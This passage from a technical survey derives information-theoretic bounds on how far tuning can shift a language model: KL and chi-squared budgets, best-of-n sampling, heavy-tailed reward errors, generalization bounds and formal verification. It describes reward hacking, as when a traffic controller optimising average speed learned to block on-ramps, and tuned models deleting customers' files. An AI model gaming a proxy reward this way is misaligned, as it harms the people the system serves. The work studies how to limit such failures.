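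For a given prompt, write ref(y) for the probability that the reference model gives the answer y, and π(y) for the probability that the tuned model does. The divergence is

D = E_π[ln(π(y)/ref(y))]

where E_π is an average over the tuned model's answers. Whatever an answer causes comes later in the chain, so by the data-processing inequality for KL divergence, D also limits how much tuning can change the distribution of any consequence. That includes consequences the reward model doesn't measure.

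### The largest possible gain in reward

Let R be the reward of an answer and G the amount by which tuning raises its average. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, bounds G with the inequality behind MINE, which holds for any function f of the answer:

E_π[f] ≤ D + ln E_ref[exp f]

Choose f = t · (R − E_ref[R]) for some positive t, so that the left side is tG. R is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if the last term is at most t²σ²/2 for every t. Dividing by t then gives

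G ≤ D/t + tσ²/2

and the best choice, t = √(2D)/σ, gives

G ≤ √(2σ² · D)

For a normally distributed reward, σ is the standard deviation. For a reward between 0 and 1, it is at most ½.

The same argument applied to −R limits how far an average can fall. This limit also applies to the true quality of the answers, even though nobody scores it, provided that true quality is sub-Gaussian under the reference model. With a budget of 2 nats, average true quality can fall by at most 2σ. This is a weak guarantee because, if quality is normally distributed, an answer 2σ below average is worse than about 98% of the reference model's answers.

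Best-of-n sampling raises the reward without changing the model's weights. The reference model writes n answers to each prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score. To calculate D, replace each score by its rank u, the share of the reference model's answers that score lower. For a random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, it has density n · u^(n−1), and the average of ln u is −1/n. So

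D = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Mroueh proves that this is an upper limit when scores can tie. For example, if the reward only separates passes from fails and half of all answers pass, D for best-of-16 is 0.69 nats instead of 1.84.

For normally distributed rewards, the bound is close to the actual gain:

| Answers sampled | KL divergence | Bound on the gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
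| 4 | 0.64 nats | 1.13σ | 1.03σ |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 1.92σ | 1.77σ |
| 100 | 3.62 nats | 2.69σ | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 3.44σ | 3.24σ |

Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that the measured reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, D. Mroueh showed that a better tuning algorithm can't exceed this rate, because the limit depends only on D and the tails of the reward under the reference model. If the tails are somewhat heavier than sub-Gaussian, the bound gains a further term proportional to D.

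Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the bound with an exact value for the best possible tuned model. If the penalty is λ times the divergence, that model multiplies each answer's probability by e^(R/λ) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

ln(π(y)/ref(y)) = R/λ − ln Z

Here ln Z is the rescaling constant. Averaging both sides over the tuned model's answers gives D(π‖ref) on the left, and averaging over the reference model's answers gives −D(ref‖π). Subtracting the two equations removes the constant:

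G = λ · (D(π‖ref) + D(ref‖π))

A model can reach the older bound, √(2σ² · D), when rewards are normally distributed. Both divergences then equal σ²/2λ², so the exact gain is σ²/λ, which equals the bound. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the bound as one that no model can reach, which is too strong.

The gain can also be written as a covariance under the reference model, so a firm can estimate the limit before any tuning, typically from fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt. The estimate converges slowly when λ is small, because it then depends heavily on rare answers with very high rewards.

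In tests on summarising online posts and on answering harmful requests safely, best-of-n came close to the estimated limit at every KL budget. Two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, stayed well below it, even after an extensive search for good settings. The unused part of their KL budget can still go towards unwanted changes, so the shortfall is not a safety margin.

All these limits concern the reward that the firm optimises, which is usually an imperfect proxy for what it wants. If the proxy overrates an answer, tuning multiplies that answer's probability by an extra factor of e^(error/λ), before rescaling. For an answer overrated by 3 points, the factor is about 20 when λ is 1 and about 400 when λ is ½. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging the scores of several reward models reduces the effect of these errors if they average out to zero, but averaging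 doesn't remove an error that all the models share.

### What a KL budget allows for rare harm

Suppose the reference model, connected to a customer's computer, deletes files it should keep with probability p. Let q be the probability that the tuned model does so. Whether the files survive depends on the answer, so

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ D

If p is one in a million and the budget is 5 nats, q can rise to about 41%. A tuned model that deletes the files 41% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference model stays within the budget. If the reference model deleted the files a thousand times less often, the limit would still be 27%, because the number of nats needed to make an event common grows only logarithmically with how rare it was.

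Capping the log-ratio at 5 nats for every answer keeps any answer from becoming more than e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely, so the probability of deletion is at most 0.015%. This guarantee is much stronger because it bounds a maximum instead of an average, as the worst-case leakage measures do.

Best-of-n sampling automatically limits how much more likely any answer can become. A harmful answer can be selected only if it is among the n samples, so best-of-16 raises its probability at most sixteenfold, from 0.0001% to 0.0016%. An auditor who knew only that the KL divergence was 1.84 nats would have to allow for a probability as high as 17%.

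Lowering the KL budget is a poor alternative. To keep the probability of the deletion below one in 10,000, the budget has to be about 0.00036 nats, which limits the gain in a normally distributed reward to 0.027σ. A cap that stops any answer from becoming more than 100 times as likely gives the same protection but allows a gain of up to 2.67σ. A firm can reach that gain by choosing at random among the best-scoring 1% of the reference model's answers. Jessica Taylor proposed this method, called a "quantilizer", in 2016.

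For an ordinary tuned model, the firm can enforce a cap when the model runs. It can calculate the probability of any answer under both models, discard every answer whose log-ratio exceeds 5, and replace it with a fresh answer from the reference model. No answer is then more than 149 times as likely as under the reference model. If tuning has changed the model a great deal, most answers will exceed the cap and the user will mainly get the reference model's answers.

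The firm also has to know p, the rate at which the reference model deletes files. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below one in a million runs, the firm needs about three million runs without a deletion. Those runs must use the same kinds of prompts the tuned model will receive, because an attacker may find a prompt that makes even the reference model respond badly.

Reported budgets may be further averaged over prompts or tokens, which can hide large divergences. A divergence of 5 nats averaged over prompts may mean 500 nats on 1% of them and none on the rest. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token answer.

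### Reward errors with heavy tails

The square-root bound assumes that very high rewards are extremely rare under the reference model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens without this assumption. In the paper, the measured reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the reward model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

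Suppose the error in the measured reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t above 1. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion answers. If tuning makes such answers 1% of the total, the average measured reward rises by about 15 points, and the tuned model's KL divergence from the original is 0.15 nats. Tuning can achieve the same gain with a divergence of 0.0003 nats by producing errors above a million once in 100,000 answers. If the reward were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 15 points would require at least 112 nats.

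Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, any target reward and any positive KL budget, however small, some tuned model reaches the target within the budget. In the example, the model gives its old answers 99.999% of the time, so users see almost no improvement. If the true utility V is not heavy-tailed, the most that a tuned model can gain in V over the reference model shrinks to zero as the budget does.

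The theorem does not imply that training will find one of these models. Kwa and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that a bounded reward avoids the problem. But bounding a reward can create another error. For example, if a trading program's reward ignores losses beyond some size, it does not discourage the largest ones.

If X and V are independent and neither is heavy-tailed, the result is much more favourable. As the firm relaxes the penalty, the true utility of the best tuned model grows without limit, provided V itself has no upper limit. Independence matters here. Suppose V is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except for mediocre answers, those with V between −1 and 1, where its error has mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. Selecting answers with ever higher scores then mostly selects mediocre ones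 with lucky errors, and their true utility levels off at 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the mediocre answers, those with V near 1 need the least luck.)

They tested whether two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normal. So did the larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a language model, but its scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences that the larger model overrated. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the average text, but the language model was so unlikely to write it that using it for 1% of answers would mean a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score by only 0.02.

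These results suggest light tails, but they come from a limited search of only two early reward models. They are also hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' finding that true quality eventually falls as optimisation continues. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true utility are dependent, so that answers the reward model scores far too highly tend to be bad.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports a harsher test, in which the optimisation searched for token sequences that exploit the reward model. With a KL penalty, the rewards became heavier-tailed than a normal distribution, and the score from a separate reward model, used as a check, rose sharply and then collapsed. With a Rényi penalty, that score typically rose and then levelled off. Light tails in a sample of ordinary answers therefore don't guarantee light tails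 under optimisation. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes auditing a reward model's tail before using the model for best-of-n selection. The audit requires independent checks of the answers.

The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

D_α = ln(E_π[(π(y)/ref(y))^(α−1)]) / (α − 1)

A higher order gives more weight to answers that tuning has made much more likely. As α falls to 1, D_α approaches the KL divergence, and as α grows without limit it approaches the largest log-ratio of any answer. At α = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence:

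χ² = E_π[π(y)/ref(y)] − 1

For best-of-16, χ² is at most 7.26. That bound alone limits the probability of the one-in-a-million deletion to 0.27%. The KL divergence limits it to 17%, and the cap on every answer limits it to 0.0016%.

### From a correlated proxy to a guaranteed gain

Chi-squared divergence also makes it possible to guarantee an improvement in the true reward, which a KL budget alone doesn't. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r under the reference model. In one example, autonomous cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. A system trained only to raise the average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Laidlaw and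 colleagues call this reward hacking, which they define as optimising a correlated proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference model.

To derive the guarantee, let P be the proxy and T the true reward, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference model. Let w = π(y)/ref(y). Under the reference model, w has mean 1 and variance χ², and tuning raises the averages of P and T by

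G_P = cov(w, P)

G_T = cov(w, T)

The difference P − rT has variance 1 − r², and a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. So

G_P − r · G_T = cov(w, P − rT) ≤ √(χ² · (1 − r²))

G_T ≥ (G_P − √(χ² · (1 − r²))) / r

If χ² is 1 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation, the true reward must rise by at least 0.63 standard deviations when r = 0.9 and by at least 0.33 when r = 0.6. The limit on χ² restricts how far tuning can exploit the part of the proxy that doesn't match the true reward, whereas correlation alone gave little protection against a nonlinear stage.

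Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a sharper bound:

G_T ≥ r · G_P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G_P²)

The bound is the change in the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. In the same example, the proxy gain of one standard deviation is the largest that χ² = 1 allows, so the whole change in w goes into raising the proxy and none is left to lower the true reward. The guaranteed gains are therefore 0.9 and 0.6.

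Both bounds are positive exactly when G_P² exceeds (1 − r²) · χ². Stronger optimisation makes this condition harder to meet, because in best-of-n sampling χ² grows roughly in proportion to n while G_P grows very slowly. With normally distributed proxy scores, the correlation r must be above 0.42 for best-of-4, 0.76 for best-of-16 and 0.93 for best-of-100. For best-of-16, the sharper bound guarantees a gain of 0.70 standard deviations at r = 0.9 but no gain at r = 0.6. If the two rewards were jointly Gaussian, the gain at r = 0.6 would be 1.06 standard deviations. The guarantee is lower because it has to hold even if the true reward is worst for the answers that tuning makes more likely.

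For systems that act repeatedly, it matters which distributions the divergence compares. Penalizing each action's difference from a reference program can miss a slow drift. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a program that saved money by giving slightly less insulin than the reference at each step brought patients to very different glucose levels. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often each program reaches each combination of situation and action. They prove that almost every penalty on the actions alone fails, in general, to guarantee the true reward. For a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, the two comparisons are the same.

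They tested the method in five settings, with a large reward model as the "true" reward for the chatbot. The table gives the median true reward, and higher is better:

| Setting | Reference | Proxy, no limit | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
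| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy without a limit did worse than the reference in every setting. Optimising it with a chi-squared penalty did better in all five, by a wide margin for insulin but only slightly for the chatbot and the pandemic. However, these figures use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a firm can't identify if it can't measure the true reward.

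Liu and colleagues trained directly against the worst true reward and got better worst-case results than Laidlaw's method in the same kinds of settings. When they sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic settings, their method had a higher average and less variation over a wide range of correlations. For the chatbot, an ensemble of reward models improved only slightly on the reference.

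The guarantee still depends on r, which somebody has to supply. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values of r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. This procedure tunes r for training and doesn't measure how well the proxy matches the truth. A firm could estimate r by having experts judge a random sample of the reference model's answers, but the sample could miss rare answers with very large errors.

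Estimating χ² is also difficult. Both methods train a second network to tell the tuned system's behaviour from the reference's, and an undertrained network can miss situations that the reference never visits. Neither theorem covers those situations, because the correlation places no limit on the true reward there. Liu and colleagues found that systems trained with Laidlaw's original method still visited some of them, and that training the second network for longer reduced the problem. They left out the runs that entered such situations when calculating worst-case rewards, and reported their frequency separately. They found none in the insulin and pandemic experiments, but note that the network may have failed to detect them.

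### A proxy that is close everywhere

No limit on tuning is necessary if the proxy is accurate enough for every possible answer, as Wentworth argued in the exchange about the radio leak. Suppose the proxy P never differs from the true utility T by more than ε. Let a be the answer with the highest proxy score and b the one with the highest true utility. Then

T(a) ≥ P(a) − ε ≥ P(b) − ε ≥ T(b) − 2ε

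If a proxy reward is always within ε of the true reward, maximising the proxy gives a true reward at most 2ε below the maximum, however powerful the optimiser. For best-of-16 sampling, Mroueh's bound on total variation limits the difference between the proxy gain and the true gain to 1.56ε.

A small average error does not give this guarantee. Suppose the proxy is exact except for one answer in a million, which it overrates by 1,000 points. Its average error under the reference model is only 0.001, but an unrestricted optimiser may choose the overrated answer every time. With a KL limit of 5 nats, the average error can still reach 410 points. If no answer may become more than 100 times as likely, the average error can't exceed 0.1. A firm that limits how much more likely each answer can become can therefore rely on an average error estimated from samples. If optimisation is unrestricted, the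 firm needs a bound on the error for every answer.

In simple cases, such a bound follows from how the proxy works. If a courier company ranks routes by their true delivery time, rounded to the nearest minute, it knows that ε is half a minute, so its chosen route is at most one minute slower than the best. There is no comparable argument for a neural reward model, and checking each answer is impossible because, according to Kwa and colleagues, there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences.

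## Information about the training data and error on new data

A model can score well on its training data by memorising it. Suppose the bank trains a scoring model on 50,000 past files, and the model predicts repayment wrongly for 4% of them. The bank wants to know how often the model will be wrong about new applicants. The generalization gap is the error rate on new files minus the error rate on the training files. To bound it, we can treat training as another stage, which takes in the training set and outputs the trained weights, W. From here on, S stands for the training set instead of the protected attribute. If W carries little information about S, the model can't have memorised much.

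### A cap on what the weights retain

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, compare real training with an imaginary case in which the model W has the same distribution but is independent of the training files S. The average gap between training error and error on new data is zero in the imaginary case, because the model has never seen the files. The KL divergence between the two cases is I(W;S), as in the proof for PAC privacy.

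Suppose that, for any fixed weights, the loss on a random file is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ. The average loss over n independent files is then sub-Gaussian with parameter σ/√n. The calculation that limited the gain in reward from tuning, with I(W;S) in place of D and σ/√n in place of σ, now gives

E[gap] ≤ √(2σ² · I(W;S)/n)

For losses between 0 and 1, σ is at most ½. To guarantee an average gap of at most 5 points with 50,000 files, the bank needs

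I(W;S) ≤ 2 · 50,000 · 0.05² = 250 nats

That is about 361 bits for the whole training set, or about as much as eleven 32-bit weights can store. A network with a million such weights could store 32 million bits. It may retain far less information about the training set, but the bank would have to prove that, and it can rarely prove an upper bound using estimates from samples.

Some training procedures are guaranteed to stay within the cap. If the bank only picks the best of 1,000 ready-made scoring rules, W contains at most ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats of information about the training data, and the gap is at most 0.8 points. Differential privacy can also guarantee this. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) cites the result that an ε-differentially private training program reveals at most ½ε²n nats about n independent examples. With ε =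 0.1, this limit is exactly 250 nats.

The guarantee holds on average over training sets, but the bank trains on only one. Xu and Raginsky also prove a version for a single training run. To keep the gap within 5 points with 95% probability, that version requires I(W;S) to be at most 2.9 nats instead of 250. A cap on the average still allows rare training runs that retain a great deal of information about the training data, as with the faulty log.

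### Versions that stay finite

If the data are continuous, I(W;S) can be infinite, as I(X;Z) was for deterministic networks. This happens even if W is the average of 50,000 normally distributed numbers, which hardly depends on any one of them. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) instead uses the information W carries about each example. The correlation between the average and any one number is 1/√n, so by the Gaussian formula W carries about 0.00001 nats about that number. For losses between 0 and 1, this bounds the gap at about 0.2 percentage points.

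This version fails if the weights can copy an example. Suppose the bank approves anyone who earns at least as much as the lowest-earning past borrower who repaid. W is then one borrower's exact income, and the information W contains about that borrower is infinite.

Steinke and Zakynthinou avoid this by asking an easier question. Imagine 2n files arranged in n pairs, with a coin toss for each pair that decides which of the two files goes into the training set. Conditional mutual information (CMI) is the information that W gives about the coin tosses to someone who already has all 2n files:

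CMI = I(W; coins | all 2n files) ≤ n bits

Revealing one file completely now costs one bit, however many digits the file contains. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound is

E[gap] ≤ √(2 · CMI/n)

Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that a rule computed from only k of the training files has a CMI of at most k · ln(2n) nats. The income rule depends on one file, so its CMI is at most 11.5 nats and its average gap is at most 2.1 points. The guarantee for a single run is again weaker, because their bound on the average squared gap allows the gap to exceed 5 points in up to 29% of runs.

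### A guarantee for the model in hand

PAC-Bayes bounds hold with high probability over the training set. The simplest version starts with a prior, a probability that the bank assigns to every possible model w before it sees the data. For one fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the gap exceeds g to e^(−2ng²). The bank accepts a total failure probability of δ and gives each model the share δ · prior(w). Solving for g shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

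gap(w) ≤ √((ln(1/prior(w)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

For a gap of 5 points with 95% confidence, ln(1/prior(w)) can be as large as 247 nats. Requiring 95% confidence lowers this limit by only 3 nats, because the bank can look up the prior probability of the model it actually got, whereas I(W;S) is an average over all the models it might have got.

A high prior probability is equivalent to a short code, so a model qualifies if the bank can compress it to 356 bits with a code chosen in advance. More general PAC-Bayes bounds allow random weights and replace ln(1/prior(w)) with the KL divergence of the trained distribution of weights from the prior. With the best prior, the average of that divergence is the mutual information I(W;S). *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) derives both the PAC-Bayes bounds and the mutual-information bounds from one inequality.

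The prior can make a large difference when data are scarce. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) studies prompts, instructions that a developer optimises on labelled examples without changing the language model's weights. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. If the prior treats all such prompts as equally likely, each one takes 216 nats to encode, and with 1,000 examples the bound guarantees only that the gap is below 33 points. If the prior favours fluent text and the chosen prompt takes 3 nats per token, the limit falls to 18 points.

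The bank can also get this kind of guarantee more simply, by keeping some files out of training. The model does not depend on those files, so the formula needs no prior, and 600 held-out files are enough for a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, whatever the model's size. If the bank tests 1,000 models on the held-out files and keeps the best, it needs about 2,000 files for the same margin. Information bounds are more useful when there is too little data to hold any back, or when researchers want to explain why a training method generalizes.

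### Bounds on internal layers

In 2019, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured that a network generalizes well if an internal representation Z carries little information about the input X. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues found a counterexample the following year. To illustrate the problem, suppose an encoder for loan applications sets Z to 1 for the training files of people who repaid and to 0 for every other file. A model that copies Z makes no errors on the training set. But new files almost never match the training files, so Z is nearly always 0, I(X;Z) is close to zero, and the model refuses almost every new applicant.

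Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, add the missing term. They prove that, with high probability, the gap is at most of the order of

√((I(X;Z|Y) + I(encoder;S))/n)

where Y is the correct answer. I(X;Z|Y) measures what Z retains about the input beyond that answer, and I(encoder;S) measures what the encoder's weights retain about the training set. The memorising encoder has a small value of the former but a very large value of the latter. The main theorem assumes finitely many possible inputs and encoders, which is true on a digital computer. It holds for every layer, so the layer with the smallest bound gives the guarantee.

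Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and estimated both terms. The representation term alone, at its smallest value over the layers, had a correlation of 0.71 with the gap in loss. The correlation was only 0.29 for the information in all the weights, and 0.85 for the sum of the two terms. The sum's advantage is less clear by rank correlation, which was 0.863 for the sum and 0.848 for the representation term averaged over layers. These results support the theory, but they rely on added noise and an approximate model of the weights, and they do not prove a limit on any network's error.

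*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (He, Yu and Goldfeld, 2024) compares the distribution of a layer's output on training examples with its distribution on new ones. Its bound on the average gap between training error and error on new data assumes a sub-Gaussian loss and independent examples. The data-processing inequality implies that the bound never increases from one layer to the next.

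The improvement can be tiny, though. For one simple classification problem, the bound has an explicit formula. With 100 examples, two-dimensional inputs and a loss between 0 and 4, it falls from 0.2836 at the input to 0.2832 at the output.

To get a larger reduction, He, Yu and Goldfeld use strong data-processing inequalities, which need random stages. Dropout provides one source of randomness by switching off each unit of a layer with probability δ. For a layer of d units, the contraction coefficient is 1 − δ^d. With δ = 0.5, the coefficient is 0.75 for two units but within 10⁻³⁰ of 1 for 100 units, so the theorem gives almost no benefit in layers of realistic width. They also derive a bound from the Wasserstein distance. This bound need not shrink with depth, and in a ten-layer example it was smallest at layer 3, 5 or 7, depending on how they generated the weights.

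### When learning succeeds but the bound does not explain it

A model can generalize well even when I(W;S) is large. For example, a training program could fit a good scoring rule and also copy every training file into spare weights that never affect a prediction. One remedy is to measure the information in the model's losses instead of its weights.

That remedy is not always enough. In *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) study problems in which the loss is a convex function of the weights, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the training loss, works well on these problems. With suitable settings, its expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest possible loss by an amount of order 1/√n.

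The information bound for these problems is of order √(I/n), where I is either I(W;S) or CMI. It explains the success of gradient descent only if I stays below some constant as n grows. Haghifam and colleagues construct problems in which I grows too fast. The loss-based variant also fails, as do the PAC-Bayes bounds they examine. Adding Gaussian noise to the final weights does not help, because noise that hides enough of the training data also raises the training loss too much.

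*Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2023) shows that in such problems the information about the training data may have to grow with the number of weights, even though the number of examples needed for learning does not. Attias and colleagues (2024) proved that for some convex problems, any algorithm that gets within ε of the lowest loss must have a CMI of order at least 1/ε². About 1/ε² examples are enough to reach that loss. An algorithm that learns from so few examples must therefore retain at least a fixed amount of information per example, so √(2 · CMI/n) does not shrink as n grows.

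These counterexamples are worst cases built for the purpose, so a bound may still work for a particular network and dataset. According to *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples* (2023), almost all existing bounds fail on them except "chained" ones, which add up information at successively finer levels of detail. *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2023) combines information measures with a measure of how little the model changes when one training example changes, and reports that the resulting bounds overcome the problem.

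### Values for language models

A bound is vacuous if it adds nothing to what we already know, such as a bound that puts an error rate below 130%. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for a small network that reads handwritten digits. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for large language models by compressing them, including a version of LLaMA2 with 2 bits per parameter. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that such a bound applies to the compressed model and may not hold for the original.

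Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, give a tighter bound. They start from the code length of the compressed model per training token:

C = (parameters/tokens) · (bits per parameter) · ln 2

If a model has one parameter for every 20 training tokens and 3 bits per parameter, C is about 0.1 nats. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the limit on the gap in loss is then about 1.8 nats per token:

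- 1.2 nats for C times the loss of uniform guessing
- about 0.5 nats for smoothing, which mixes in uniform guesses so that no single loss can be enormous
- about 0.1 nats for the damage from compression
- 0.03 nats for variation in the loss

The training loss is about 2 nats, so the guaranteed limit on the loss for new data is 3.8 nats, compared with 10.8 for guessing uniformly over the whole vocabulary. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 nats to choosing among about 45.

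The bound was evaluated on the Pythia models, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using 4 bits per parameter and a failure probability of 1%. The largest model was left out because it did not compress properly. The bound improved with model size because the larger models' loss varied less and compression degraded them less. The two largest terms in the bound did not shrink, because the ratio of parameters to training tokens was fixed.

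Finzi and colleagues also bound the information in the weights by the area between the training loss curve and the final loss, which also gives a rough estimate of epiplexity. This area grew only about as fast as the square root of the number of parameters. For the Pythia models, it gave a looser bound than counting bits, but they expect it to become the better measure of complexity at 20 to 30 billion parameters.

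*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the number of active features in a model instead of its parameters. With 200,000 calibration samples, its bounds are non-vacuous but loose. All figures below are in bits per token:

| Model | Measured loss | Guaranteed limit | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case in Finzi and colleagues | 2.9 | 5.5 | 15.6 |
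| Gemma-2B | 6.4 | 13.6 | 18.0 |
| GPT-2 Small | 7.4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |

A limit of 13.6 bits corresponds to choosing among about 12,000 tokens. With only 32,000 samples, the limit for GPT-2 Small was 20.1 bits, which is vacuous.

The guarantee from Finzi and colleagues is also limited to a compressed model that mixes in about 10% uniform guesses, so roughly one token in ten of the text it generated would be random. The guarantee averages over possible next tokens in contexts from the training data, so it doesn't cover new documents. Earlier bounds did, but Finzi and colleagues report that those bounds required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely degraded its performance.

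None of these bounds limits the rate of false statements or harmful answers. To bound either rate, a firm would need a separate bound that uses that failure as the loss, and examples that someone had checked for the failure.

### What a change of distribution adds

The bank's guarantee covers average loss on new files from the same distribution as the training files. Suppose its model errs on 4% of the training files and the error rate on new files is at most 5 points higher, or 9%. If a tenth of applicants are self-employed, the model could still be wrong about 90% of them, because all its errors could fall in that group.

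The guarantee can also fail if the population changes. Let P be the distribution of the training files with their outcomes, and Q the distribution after deployment. For losses between 0 and 1, the inequality that limited the effect of tuning gives

loss under Q ≤ loss under P + √(D(Q‖P)/2)

Adding the generalization bound, the expected loss after deployment is at most

training loss + √(I(W;S)/(2n)) + √(D(Q‖P)/2)

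Suppose applicants' incomes are normally distributed and rise by a fifth of a standard deviation, while everything else about applicants with a given income stays the same. Then D(Q‖P) is 0.02 nats, and the limit on the error rate is 4 + 5 + 10 = 19%. (The inequality that limited an attacker's success in PAC privacy gives a tighter limit of 15%.) With ten times as many training files and the same 250 nats, the middle term would fall from 5 points to 1.6, but the last term would stay at 10.

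The KL divergence is infinite if the deployment data include any kind of applicant that had zero probability in training. Total variation still limits the error rate. If 20% of applicants are of a new kind and the rest are distributed as before, the error rate is at most 0.8 · 9% + 20% = 27.2%, because the model could be wrong about every new kind of applicant.

To use any of these limits, the bank has to know how far Q is from P. By the chain rule, the divergence has two parts:

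D(Q‖P) = (change in the files) + (change in outcomes for a given file)

The bank can look for changes in the files as soon as applications arrive, although a sample may not be enough to bound the divergence. Changes in outcomes are harder to detect. In a recession, the same kinds of people may apply as before but repay less often, and the bank will find out only when the loans fall due.

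## What formal verification proves, and how the two compare

Formal verification aims to prove that a property holds for every possible input. Such a proof still holds if the population changes, whereas a guarantee about an average may not. The proof requires an exact statement of the property but no sample or distribution, and it covers only what that statement includes.

### A specification and a set of inputs

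Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, describe a specification as two formulas. The precondition φ defines a set of inputs, and the postcondition ψ defines the acceptable outputs. A verifier for a network f tries to prove that

f(x) satisfies ψ for every x that satisfies φ

For the bank, φ might allow any file with an income between 20,000 and 200,000, and ψ might require that a higher income never lowers the score. Testing cannot prove this, because there are too many files to try.

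The bank's specification is global because it covers every file in a range the bank chose in advance. A local specification covers only inputs close to one example, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most two brightness levels per pixel. Singh and colleagues point out that global properties give stronger guarantees but are hard to formulate for images and text, where a single pixel or word fragment has no clear meaning. Most proofs about image classifiers are therefore local, and each new photograph needs a new proof, as with randomized smoothing.

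### Interval propagation and branching

Most networks in this field use the function relu(t), which returns t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1:

score = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁)

The score is the distance between the two inputs, so its true range is 0 to 1. Suppose we want to prove it never exceeds 1.

Interval propagation calculates a range for each step from the ranges of the step before:

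- x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ are both between −1 and 1.
- Each relu is therefore between 0 and 1.
- The sum is between 0 and 2.

Every line is correct, but the last one is too loose to prove the property. The method allows both relus to equal 1 at once, although one of them is always 0. A verifier that used only intervals would have to return "unknown". It is sound, because it never proves a false statement, but incomplete, because it can fail to prove a true one.

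Branching fixes this by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the right-hand relu is 0 and the left-hand one is between 0 and 1, so the sum is between 0 and 1. The other case is symmetric. The two cases cover the whole square, so the proof is complete.

A better bound makes the split unnecessary here. When t is between −1 and 1, relu(t) is at most (t + 1)/2, so

score ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

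The inputs cancel because they still appear in the bound. CROWN, the method behind several of the strongest verifiers, propagates linear bounds like this one through all the layers.

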